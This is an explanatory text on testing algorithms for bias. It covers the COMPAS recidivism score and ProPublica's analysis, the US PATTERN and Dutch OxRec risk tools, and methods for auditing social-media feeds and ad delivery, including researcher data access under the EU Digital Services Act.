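Recidivism scores estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. Courts, prisons and probation services use them when deciding whom to detain before trial, whom to release early and how closely to supervise people afterwards. For these scores, Y = 1 means a new offence, so a false positive is a person labelled risky who does not reoffend.

The best-known test of a recidivism score examined COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported the results in *Machine Bias*, published by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica.

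### How ProPublica tested COMPAS

Northpointe did not disclose its formula, so the reporters worked from scores and public records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the procedure:

1. Get the scores. Florida has strong open-records laws, and the Broward County sheriff released scores for all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial, so the reporters kept only the 11,757 people scored at that stage.
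2. Find each person's criminal record. They downloaded about 80,000 records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.
3. Link each score to the case that led to it, which had to have an arrest or charge date within 30 days of the assessment.
4. Define reoffending as an arrest for a new crime within two years, the period in Northpointe's own guide. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing did not count.
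5. Choose a cut-off. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1–4 low, 5–7 medium and 8–10 high. The reporters treated medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending, because the guide says these attract more interest from supervision agencies.
6. Remove people with less than two years of follow-up, which left 7,214, and count the errors for each race.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
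|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |

Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Including medium scores does not explain this gap, because when the reporters counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, Black defendants were three times as likely to be false positives.

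ProPublica also ran a regression and reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants with the same age group, sex, criminal history, type of charge and later record. The 45% applies to one kind of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 with no previous offences, a felony charge and no rearrest. His predicted chance of a medium or high score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black. This evidence is weaker than the table of errors because the regression leaves out most of the COMPAS questionnaire and uses only three age groups, which are too crude to capture the curved relationship between age and score that Rudin and colleagues found.

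### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe reanalysed the data and, in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, rejected the conclusion that COMPAS was biased, arguing that the scores were equally predictive for both races. ProPublica had counted how many of the people who were not rearrested had been labelled risky, whereas Northpointe counted how many people with each label were rearrested. These two measures give different results even when both are calculated from ProPublica's own counts.

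| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, of those with a medium or high score | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
| Rearrested, of those with a low score | 532 of 1,522 (35%) | 461 of 1,600 (29%) |
| Correct predictions overall | 64% | 67% |

A judge can draw similar conclusions from a medium or high score whatever the defendant's race. Black defendants were rearrested slightly more often than white defendants with the same label, so by Northpointe's standard any bias favoured Black defendants.

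The two sides mostly agreed on the numbers, and ProPublica had published the 63% and 59% itself. In its data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. With base rates that far apart, an imperfect score cannot equalise both predictive values and error rates.

Northpointe's reply answers the charge that a COMPAS label exaggerates the risk of Black defendants well. It does not address the burden on people who did not reoffend. Among them, Black defendants were much more likely to get a damaging label. A more accurate score could have reduced that burden. When ProPublica compared pairs of defendants, the one with the higher risk label reoffended first only about 62% of the time, for either race.

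### An error in the data

Many later studies used ProPublica's 2016 dataset, but it contained a serious mistake, which Barenstein (2019) identified in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. The reporters had kept everyone with two years of follow-up and also everyone who was rearrested within two years. Their records ended in April 2016, so people scored after April 2014 entered the data only if they were rearrested. Removing these 998 people lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

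| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| Rearrested, of those with a medium or high score | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The correction cannot change the false positive rates, because all 998 people had been rearrested and these rates are calculated only from people who were not rearrested. The miss rates barely change either, because the 998 had about the same scores as the other rearrested defendants. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds.

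The correction matters more for Northpointe's argument. In the corrected data, about half of the white defendants with medium or high scores were not rearrested, and the racial gap in predictive value grows from 4 points to 6. Barenstein notes that Northpointe had used the same data without noticing the error. Any study that used the uncorrected file to check calibration will have found too many rearrests at every score.

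### What a rearrest record leaves out

Both sides used rearrest to measure reoffending, but some people who reoffend are never caught, and police sometimes arrest innocent people. The records also came from one county and the state of Florida, so a person arrested elsewhere could appear not to have reoffended.

Unequal detection of crime can distort a comparison between groups. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups have just been released, and 400 in each group commit another crime. In each group, a score labels 280 of the 400 reoffenders high risk, and 120 of the 600 others. The true miss rate is therefore 30% in both groups, and the true false positive rate is 20%. Police then arrest half of the reoffenders in group A and three-quarters of those in group B, regardless of their scores.

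| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested | 200 | 300 |
| Arrested, labelled high risk | 140 | 210 |
| Not arrested | 800 | 700 |
| Not arrested, labelled high risk | 260 | 190 |
| Apparent miss rate | 30% | 30% |
| Apparent false positive rate | 32.5% | 27% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 35% | 52.5% |

The score treats the groups alike but appears harsher on group a. Reoffenders labeled high-risk who avoid arrest look like false positives, and group a has 140 of them while group b has 70.

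The same policing can hide a real gap. Suppose the score labels 158 of the law-abiding members of group b high risk instead of 120, which raises their true false positive rate to 26%. The apparent rate becomes 228 out of 700, or 33%, almost the same as group a's, so the tester would miss that the true rate is higher for the more heavily policed group. If police in Broward County detected a larger share of the crimes that Black defendants committed, the true gap could be wider than the one ProPublica measured.

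Wrongful arrests distort the miss rate. If police also arrest 50 innocent members of group b, only 10 of whom have a high-risk label, the group's apparent miss rate rises from 30% to 37%. The score then seems too lenient towards group b.

Calibration checks have a related weakness. In this example, both groups reoffend equally often, but 20% of group a and 30% of group b are arrested. A score of 0.20 for everyone in group a and 0.30 for everyone in group b would be perfectly calibrated to arrests, but it would wrongly suggest that group b reoffends more often. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness had the same kind of fault.

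Testers can repeat the test with a second measure of reoffending, such as violent crime, where police probably have less discretion over whether to make an arrest. ProPublica found that Black defendants were also about twice as likely to be wrongly labelled at higher risk of violence, though the violent-crime data had the same follow-up error. The Dutch government note *Recidive onderzoek* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) introduces a method that measures reoffending from police incidents. Incidents still depend on what the police notice and record, so agreement between the two measures would not rule out a shared bias.

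Detention also leaves outcomes missing, because people in custody have little opportunity to commit the crimes a score is meant to predict. ProPublica therefore required two years outside jail or prison for anyone it counted as not reoffending. Someone scored in July 2013 who then spent a year in prison could not meet this requirement by April 2016, so they stayed in the data only if rearrested. Barenstein found that an earlier cut-off date, which reduces this imbalance, did not change the main results. Judges' use of the scores is harder to correct for, since it affects who is detained and therefore whose outcomes are missing.

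### Other tests for these tools

Agencies can check calibration more easily than outsiders because they hold the scores and can follow people's later records. They should check it for sex as well as race. Among people with high COMPAS scores in Broward County, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years. A judge who took the label at face value would overestimate the risk of releasing a woman. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but ProPublica reported that the county did not use it.

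Comparing a commercial score with a simple model can show whether the score's complexity has any benefit. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid did this with ProPublica's data in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). A model that used only age and the number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. The researchers also asked people recruited online to predict reoffending from short descriptions that gave a defendant's age, sex and criminal record but not race. The majority verdicts were also right about 67% of the time.

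The recruits never saw anyone's race, yet their false positive rate was 37% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants. A gap of this kind can therefore arise from age, criminal history and the rearrest record alone. The gap can still be harmful, but this result suggests that replacing COMPAS with another score based on the same information would not remove it.

equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that the study wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, when most of these measure a person's needs and do not affect the risk score. If so, COMPAS is simpler than its critics thought, which makes it less surprising that a two-input model can match it. The company also objected that the researchers had not used an independent sample. This is a fair reason to doubt that the same two inputs would do as well elsewhere, but it does not explain why COMPAS did no better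 in Broward County.

Testers can alter inputs if they have the questionnaire and access to the software. For example, an agency could resubmit real questionnaires after changing a single answer, such as whether the person has a job, and count how many risk labels change. If the formula is public, anyone can calculate the effect of changing each answer.

### PATTERN in US federal prisons

The First Step Act of 2018 required a risk assessment system for federal prisons, which became PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs). A low score can help a prisoner leave earlier. The act also requires the Justice Department to review and validate PATTERN every year and publish the results, including tests for racial and ethnic neutrality.

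The early reviews found discrepancies in some of the measures used to build the tool. Consultants and prison staff corrected these and produced version 1.3. The *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*, from the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, reports AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79 for this version.

AUC is a poor test for bias because it measures only how well a score ranks people. If the software added ten points to every Black prisoner's score, the AUC among Black prisoners would stay the same, but many of them would move into a higher risk category. Reviewers must also compare predicted and actual reoffending in each group. The Justice Department's reviews made this comparison and found that some versions of the score overpredicted general reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners, while some underpredicted violent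 reoffending by Black prisoners. A single adjustment for race would therefore not fix both problems, even if the law allowed one.

Later reviews used more data. The third followed people for one, two and three years after release. The fourth, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), added information on individual items for each racial and ethnic group, which could help identify the inputs that cause a gap in scores.

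The reviews are public, but the reviewers are not very independent. The National Institute of Justice hired Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque to do them. Both also co-wrote *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2023), which the Justice Department's library describes as the tool's first external validation. The results may still be right, but a team without a contract with the department would provide a better check.

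### OxRec in the Netherlands

The Dutch probation service began using OxRec in 2018 to help it advise courts, prosecutors and prisons. Staff enter 13 details about a person, and the software estimates the chance of reoffending within one or two years. For general reoffending, a chance below 30% counts as low risk, 30% to 50% as medium, and above 50% as high.

The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security examined the software in 2025 and described serious faults in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"). The programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, which made estimates too low for prisoners and too high for non-prisoners. They had also entered the wrong weight for drug misuse, 0.512 instead of 0.571. In the type of model OxRec uses, the weights are exponents, so drug misuse multiplied the estimated rate of reoffending by e^0.512, or 1.67, instead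 of e^0.571, or 1.77.

Two of the original inputs were missing. The software treated everyone as if they had no severe mental illness, so it underestimated the risk for people who did. The service had removed migration background to avoid direct discrimination, but it did not retrain the model. Instead, everyone received 30.75% of the weight for having a migration background, because that was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners whose data the developers had used.

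To measure the combined effect, the inspectorate ran every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million, through both the faulty version and the intended one. This is back-to-back testing, although the inspectors also had the source code and design documents.

| Risk category from the faulty version | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
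| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The 21% of wrong categories for general reoffending is a share of input combinations, although the inspectorate and the Dutch government both describe it as a share of cases. The test gives a rare combination as much weight as a common one. Most combinations got an estimate that was too low, but the direction of the errors could be different among real people, because the service also assesses many people who are not in prison, and the swapped formulas raised their estimates. Running both versions on a random sample of the roughly 43,500 assessments made each year would give a much better estimate of how many real cases were wrong and in which direction.

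The test also did not measure bias between ethnic groups, because it compared two versions of the software without using anyone's ethnicity. The legal scholar Gijs van Dijck warned in 2020 that the neighbourhood score, one of the inputs, could act as a proxy for ethnicity. The service replied that OxRec did not ask about ethnicity, which does not address whether the neighbourhood score acts as a proxy. By 2025 the service had still not measured whether OxRec discriminated. The inspectorate concluded that using the neighbourhood score and income was unlawful without evidence that they substantially improved the predictions.

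The service says the neighbourhood score changes the estimated chance by only 0 to 2% on average. If this means percentage points, it could still move someone from 29% to 31%, and so from low to medium risk. A tester could change only the neighbourhood score in a sample of real assessments and count how often the category changes. The inspectorate also recommends retraining OxRec regularly, which should correct outdated weights. But a model retrained without migration background could rely more on neighbourhood and income, so the service would need to repeat the test afterwards.

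OxRec also lost accuracy, with its AUC falling from 0.75 among the Swedish prisoners to 0.68 in a study of 15,401 Dutch people. Staff do not have to follow its estimates, but their final judgement agreed with OxRec in 78% of cases. One training podcast told them that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin, which gave them little reason to overrule the software.

The service corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025 and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, according to a letter to parliament, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). Staff now rely on structured professional judgement, with safeguards such as review by a colleague. The service plans to bring OxRec back after fully checking the software and investigating whether the neighbourhood and income inputs discriminate.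 The government says it cannot determine whether the faulty estimates changed any advice or sentences, because nobody can reconstruct what a probation officer would have concluded without them.

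## Testing social-network rankings

No later event shows whether a social network should have put a post third instead of fifth, whereas a tester can count a recidivism score's low-risk label as a mistake if police later arrest the person. Twenty posts can appear in about 2.4 quintillion orders, and nobody has a record of the right one. Clicks and likes are a poor substitute for ground truth, because people click more on whatever the platform puts near the top.

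A second difficulty is that a platform ranks posts partly by what each user has watched, liked and skipped, so almost no two users submit the same input, and a tester sees little of it.

The system also changes constantly. Platforms are always testing variants on some users, so two people may have different versions of a feed at the same time. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds around the 2020 US election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its ordinary ranking during the experiment. The comparison may therefore not hold for the feed people usually get.

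Testers must also decide whose group membership matters. They can compare groups of people who write posts and want an audience, or groups of people who see posts and might miss a job advert.

### Four ways to collect data

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes a biased ranking that predates social networks, in a flight reservation system that American Airlines ran for travel agents. Agents tended to choose the first flight listed, and the airline put its own flights there, a technique its employees called "screen science". In 1984 US regulators required the airline to disclose the system's sorting criteria to anyone who asked. Sandvig and colleagues doubt that disclosure would work as well for a modern platform, because the code's behaviour depends on personal data. They describe four ways to study the platform's outputs instead.

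| Method | What the tester gets | Tests it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Observing real users | Feeds that volunteers received, from surveys, screenshots or a browser extension | Comparisons of exposure between groups, regression with controls |
| Asking users to run set queries | Results for the same query from many people's accounts | Comparisons between groups on identical queries, and experiments if the tester assigns queries at random |
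| Simulated accounts | Feeds of accounts whose details and behaviour the tester controls | Paired tests, metamorphic tests, adversarial search |
| Scraping | Public pages and search results, collected in bulk by a script | Exposure comparisons for rankings that everyone sees, comparisons between platforms, repeat tests over time |

Real users' feeds are the most realistic evidence but the hardest to interpret. If women see fewer job posts than men, the reason may be that they follow different accounts. A study also needs enough volunteers from each group, and their memories are unreliable. Sandvig and colleagues note that other surveys have found error rates as high as 50% when comparing what people said they did with what they had done. A browser extension that records the feed avoids relying on memory, but people may not want to share feeds that reveal their health or finances.

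Sandvig and colleagues consider set queries the most promising method. Real people run the same query from their own accounts, so the test is less likely to break the platform's rules. The tester can pay participants or recruit volunteers, but each person's history still differs.

Simulated accounts remove differences in account history because the tester writes the history too. They can also represent people who would be hard to recruit. But a new account has a thin and artificial history, and the platform may detect it. Even identical accounts get somewhat different feeds, so the tester needs some identical pairs for comparison. Suppose two identical accounts have 60% of their posts in common, while two accounts that differ only in the user's sex have 52%. The user's sex then accounts for only 8 of the 48 percentage points by which the second pair's feeds differ.

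Scraping works well for collecting public information. For example, a journalist who requested one Netflix page after another found that the company sorted films into 76,897 narrow genres. But a script that is not logged in to an account cannot show how a platform personalises its feed.

In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues feared that scraping and simulated accounts could be crimes under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Sandvig and other researchers sued the government, and in 2020 a federal court in Washington ruled that breaking a website's terms of service is not a crime under the act. Platforms can still shut researchers out, as Facebook did in 2021 when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political adverts through volunteers' browsers.

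### Measuring exposure

A selection rate is a poor measure for a feed, because every post in it has been selected but the top one gets far more attention than the last. Exposure measures give each position a weight for the attention it probably receives. A common choice, borrowed from research on search engines, is

weight = 1 / log₂(1 + rank)

Suppose a feed contains six posts, three by authors from each group.

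| Rank | Author's group | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1.00 |
| 2 | a | 0.63 |
| 3 | b | 0.50 |
| 4 | a | 0.43 |
| 5 | b | 0.39 |
| 6 | b | 0.36 |

The weights add up to 3.30, and group b's posts have 1.24 of that. Group b therefore gets about 38% of the exposure, although it wrote half the posts.

A single feed like this is very weak evidence. Three posts can occupy six places in 20 ways, and in two of those group b gets 38% or less, so a random order would produce a gap this large against group b 10% of the time. A tester needs feeds from many users. Many feeds from one user help less, because they resemble each other.

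The result also depends on the weights, which are a guess about how people read. With a weight of 1/rank, which assumes that attention falls faster, group b's share drops to 29%. If everyone reads all six posts, its share is 50%. A tester who can record how long each post stays on the screen should use those times as the weights instead.

A simpler measure looks only at the top of the list. Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, examined the tool that recruiters use to find candidates. One of their measures, MinSkew@k, divides each group's share of the top k places by its expected share, takes the logarithm, and reports the lowest result. Group b has one of the first three places in the feed above and half of all the posts, so

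MinSkew@3 = ln[(1/3) / (1/2)] ≈ −0.41

A value of zero means every group has its expected share. For many job searches, Behzad and colleagues found too few members of minority groups near the top. They had to infer each candidate's gender and race, and they could not see everything LinkedIn knew about the candidates. The result is good evidence of unequal exposure but doesn't establish that LinkedIn ranked equally suitable people differently.

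*An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021) adapts Becker's outcome test for an auditor who sees the order, the groups and the outcomes, but not the features behind the ranking. If a platform ranks only by expected outcome, swapping a post from group a with a lower one from group b should not improve results on average. Suppose some feeds show a group a video at rank 2 and a group b video at rank 3, and viewers finish 10% of the group a videos and 12% of the group b videos. The platform could have got more completed views by swapping them, so it seems to rank group b too low. Higher positions normally attract more attention, so adjusting for position would strengthen the evidence.

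This test uses the platform's own aim as the standard. If viewers are prejudiced against authors from group b and skip their videos, a platform that ranks those videos last will pass the test.

### What a chronological feed assumes

To find out how much of a gap in exposure the ranking causes, a tester can compare it with a chronological feed, which puts the newest post first. Suppose chronological order would put group b's three posts at ranks 2, 4 and 5, giving them 44% of the exposure. The timing of the posts then accounts for 6 points of the group's shortfall from 50%, and the platform's ranking accounts for the other 6.

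The comparison with a chronological feed treats posting time as neutral, although such a feed gives more exposure to people who post often and when their followers are awake. It also assumes that both feeds draw on the same posts, but real ranked feeds add posts from accounts the user does not follow, which a chronological feed of followed accounts would not include. If people stop reading sooner on one feed than the other, posts at the same rank get different amounts of attention in each.

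A chronological feed used as a baseline can also contain some of the bias that the tester is trying to measure, because users may have found some of the accounts they follow through the platform's recommendations.

### Condor

Sometimes a tester has a finished ranking and no baseline, and cannot submit queries. Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*, developed a method called Condor for this situation. The tester needs each person's position, protected attribute A and relevant features X. The hypothesis is that A gives no further information about a person's position once the tester knows X:

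P(position | X, A) = P(position | X)

For a list of 1,000 video makers, X might include their subject, number of followers and how often they post. Condor then works as follows:

1. Calculate how similar each pair of people is in features, in protected attribute and in position.
2. Remove the part of the similarity in attribute and position that the features explain. This resembles a regression with controls, but it allows for curves and for features that work in combination.
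3. Turn what remains into distances between people, and measure how closely the two sets of distances match.
4. Keep the features and the ranking fixed, and generate 1,000 artificial versions of A from a model that predicts A from X. The p-value is the share of these versions that match the ranking at least as closely as the real A does.

If dᵢⱼ is the remaining distance between persons i and j in position, and eᵢⱼ the remaining distance in A, both adjusted to average zero, the score in step 3 is

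score = Σdᵢⱼeᵢⱼ / √(Σdᵢⱼ² × Σeᵢⱼ²)

The sums run over all pairs of people. The score is 0 if no connection remains and 1 if the two sets of distances match perfectly. If 12 of the 1,000 artificial versions score as high as the real attribute, the p-value is 0.012.

Ferrara and colleagues pair Condor with an ordinary test that ignores the features. If neither test finds a connection between A and position, the ranking passes. If only the ordinary test finds one, A influences the ranking through the features. If both tests find one, the researchers infer that A influences the ranking directly.

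The remaining result is a connection that appears only after controlling for the features. They call this causally impossible, which is true only if separate effects never cancel out. Effects did cancel out in an earlier example, where a lender treated group b worse at every income level but still approved equal numbers from both groups. A tester who gets this result from a ranking should investigate it.

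In one check, Ferrara and colleagues replaced the protected attribute with random noise. Condor correctly reported no influence, while two of the three rival methods wrongly reported one. On the COMPAS data, the researchers built rankings by mixing a score based on relevant features with one based on protected attributes. When the protected part had less than half the weight, Condor and its rivals reported no influence. Those rankings did use the protected attributes, so Condor may miss a modest direct influence, although the researchers describe the result as correct.

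They also applied it to five public datasets, none of them from a social feed, and found a direct influence of race on income in census data. The "rankings" in this experiment were lists of people ordered by a recorded result, such as income, so the finding concerns incomes in the data, not the behaviour of any ranking software.

Condor would be easiest to apply to a public list, such as search results for people. A personalised feed is harder because it gives every user a different short ranking, and much of X is the user's own history. The choice of features matters as much here as the choice of controls does in a regression. Size is a smaller problem because, although the full calculation takes about eight times as long for twice as many people, faster approximations exist.

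### Audits of X and TikTok

Most large audits of feeds compare political sides, which the law often does not protect as it does race or sex. The same designs would work for protected groups.

The largest experiment was Twitter's own. When the company introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological one. In *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2022) used this group, which included nearly 2 million accounts active each day, to study tweets by legislators in seven countries in 2020. For each party, they calculated

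amplification = (share of ranked-timeline users reached / share of chronological-timeline users reached − 1) × 100%

In Canada, the Liberals' tweets reached a 43% larger share of users with the ranked timeline than without it, and the Conservatives' tweets reached a 167% larger share. In Britain, the increases were 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The mainstream right had the larger increase in six of the seven countries, all except Germany.

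Because users were randomly assigned to a timeline, differences between the people who choose each one cannot explain these results. But over four years, the ranking could have changed whom people followed, so the figures combine its immediate effect with any effect on those choices. The researchers found no significant link between party and amplification for individual politicians. The party and individual results can both hold because a party's reach counts each user once, however many of its politicians that user sees. The study couldn't identify which part of the ranking favoured the right, and the platform has since changed its owner, name and algorithm.

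For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), outside researchers Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The ranked feed contained more conservative posts and fewer posts from traditional news organisations. Users who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on some issues, but switching the other way had no comparable effect.

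The likely reason is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching back. This is direct evidence of the problem with follow lists. A tester who moves existing users to a chronological feed will probably underestimate how much the ranking has affected them.

Simulated accounts let researchers test a ranking without the influence of a real user's history. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025) ran 120 of them on X for six weeks around the 2024 US election. Accounts that followed one political side saw more of that side and less of the other. New accounts that had expressed no preference saw more posts from the right than from the left. These accounts had made no choices that could explain the skew, so the cause must be the platform's defaults or the supply and popularity of posts.

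TikTok is harder to test because its main feed has no chronological version to compare with. For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues ran 323 experiments with simulated accounts set in New York, Texas and Georgia. Each account first watched videos favoring one party, and the researchers then recorded what TikTok recommended to it. Across more than 394,000 videos, accounts trained on Republican videos got about 11.8% more recommendations from their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more recommendations from the opposing side than the Republican accounts did.

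The gaps remained when the researchers controlled for likes, views, shares and comments. That makes popularity a less likely explanation, though TikTok's own ranking had already influenced those counts. The design gives good evidence that TikTok treated the two kinds of account differently, but it doesn't show whether anyone at the company wanted that, or how large the gap was for people with longer and more varied histories.

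### Who sees an advert

Advertising is easier to test in one respect, because the tester can buy adverts and see who receives them. But the audience depends not only on the platform's ranking but also on whom advertisers target, the auction in which they compete for each viewer, and what viewers click on.

Competition between advertisers can alone cause a gap in who sees an advert. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran an advert in 191 countries for careers in science and technology, aimed equally at men and women. Over 20% more men than women saw it, largely because other advertisers had made young women more expensive to reach.

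*Discrimination through Optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) separated Facebook's own effect on who sees an advert from the effects of targeting and competition. The researchers held both constant by running different adverts at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, adverts for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and adverts for taxi drivers reached an audience that was 75% Black.

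Facebook reported viewers' region but not their race, so the researchers used North Carolina's voter records to build an audience with only white people in some regions and only Black people in others. They then repeated the test with the regions reversed.

Viewers' clicks could still have caused the gaps if Facebook had learned from early responses. To check this, the researchers made some pictures almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could read the image. Adverts with stereotypically male pictures still went to more men. Viewers couldn't see the pictures, so Facebook's software must have predicted from the image who would be interested.

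A platform could reply that men are more likely to be qualified for lumber jobs. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) addressed this by pairing jobs with similar requirements but different existing workforces. One pair was delivery driver jobs at Domino's, where nearly all drivers were men, and Instacart, where more than half were women. If qualifications explained the gap, both adverts should reach about the same share of women.

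On Facebook, the share of women in the adverts' audiences differed significantly within all three pairs of jobs tested, and the difference always matched the gender skew of the existing workforce. LinkedIn showed no such gap. Comparing these paired jobs is a much stronger test of discrimination than comparing lumberjacks with cashiers, because it leaves the platform with fewer legitimate explanations for a gap. It can still miss bias that affects both adverts in a pair equally.

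The same researchers used pairs again in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) and found that Meta showed adverts for for-profit colleges to relatively more Black users than adverts for public universities. When testers have to infer each viewer's group, wrong guesses can hide such a gap, as they can with approval rates. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* addresses this problem.

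Equality bodies have accepted simpler evidence. In a British test in 2021, the campaign group Global Witness found that Facebook showed an advert for mechanics to an audience that was 96% male, and one for nursery nurses to an audience that was 95% female. After complaints based on similar tests, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in February 2025 that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing job adverts. France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion that October. Neither body can force Meta to change its system. But under EU equality law, a gap this large can require the company to justify it, so complainants do not need to see the code.

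In a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta agreed to make the audience for housing adverts more like the group the advertiser had targeted. Its system compares the two groups as the advert runs and adjusts delivery. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, found that this reduced the gaps between the two groups but raised the cost of reaching each person.

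They also criticised the settlement for counting views instead of people. If 500 men see a housing advert once each and 100 women see it five times each, men and women have equal numbers of views, but five-sixths of the people who saw the advert are men.

### Getting data under EU law

Researchers rely on these methods more than they used to because platforms have closed older tools. According to Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, X ended academics' free access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, which tracked public posts, in 2024.

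The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal claim to some of this data. It covers platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT were added in August 2026. Article 40 of the act offers two routes to the data, both only for studying "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination.

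Researchers apply directly to the platform for public data, such as posts and their view counts. For internal data, they must apply to a national regulator for vetted researcher status. This second route matters more for bias tests because, as the Weizenbaum Institute explains, it covers personalised recommendation histories. A tester could use these histories to measure exposure from what people saw. Researchers have also asked for the results of platforms' internal A/B tests.

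*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists seven criteria for applicants. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data, request only the data the project needs, study systemic risks, and publish their results free of charge. Journalists and campaign groups could not meet the first criterion on their own.

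Researchers can apply in their own country, but the regulator where the platform is based makes the decision. This is usually the Irish regulator, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 listed services in September 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán (2025). If the regulator approves the project, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, for example because the data would expose trade secrets. A study that compares two platforms needs two applications.

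The route opened in late October 2025, and progress has been slow. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) recounts how one team applied on the first day to study TikTok. The regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026 for failing five of the seven criteria. It said, among other things, that the team had not proved its status or its independence from commercial interests.

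Before the launch, 103 researchers told the Irish regulator that they planned to apply within a year, with an expected total of 602 applications, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. The paperwork has probably discouraged some people, and others may be waiting to see which applications succeed. Regulators had still not approved any by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which are notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

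The European Commission can fine platforms that withhold data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. It has less reason to penalise a platform for withholding internal data until a regulator has approved a request and the platform has refused it.

Two other parts of the act help testers without requiring an application. Peers notes that the largest platforms must offer a feed not based on profiling and publish a searchable record of their adverts. A tester in the EU can therefore run simulated accounts with profiling on and off and compare who gets exposure in each feed. The feed without profiling may rank posts by popularity instead of time, so the tester should check its ordering before using it as a baseline.
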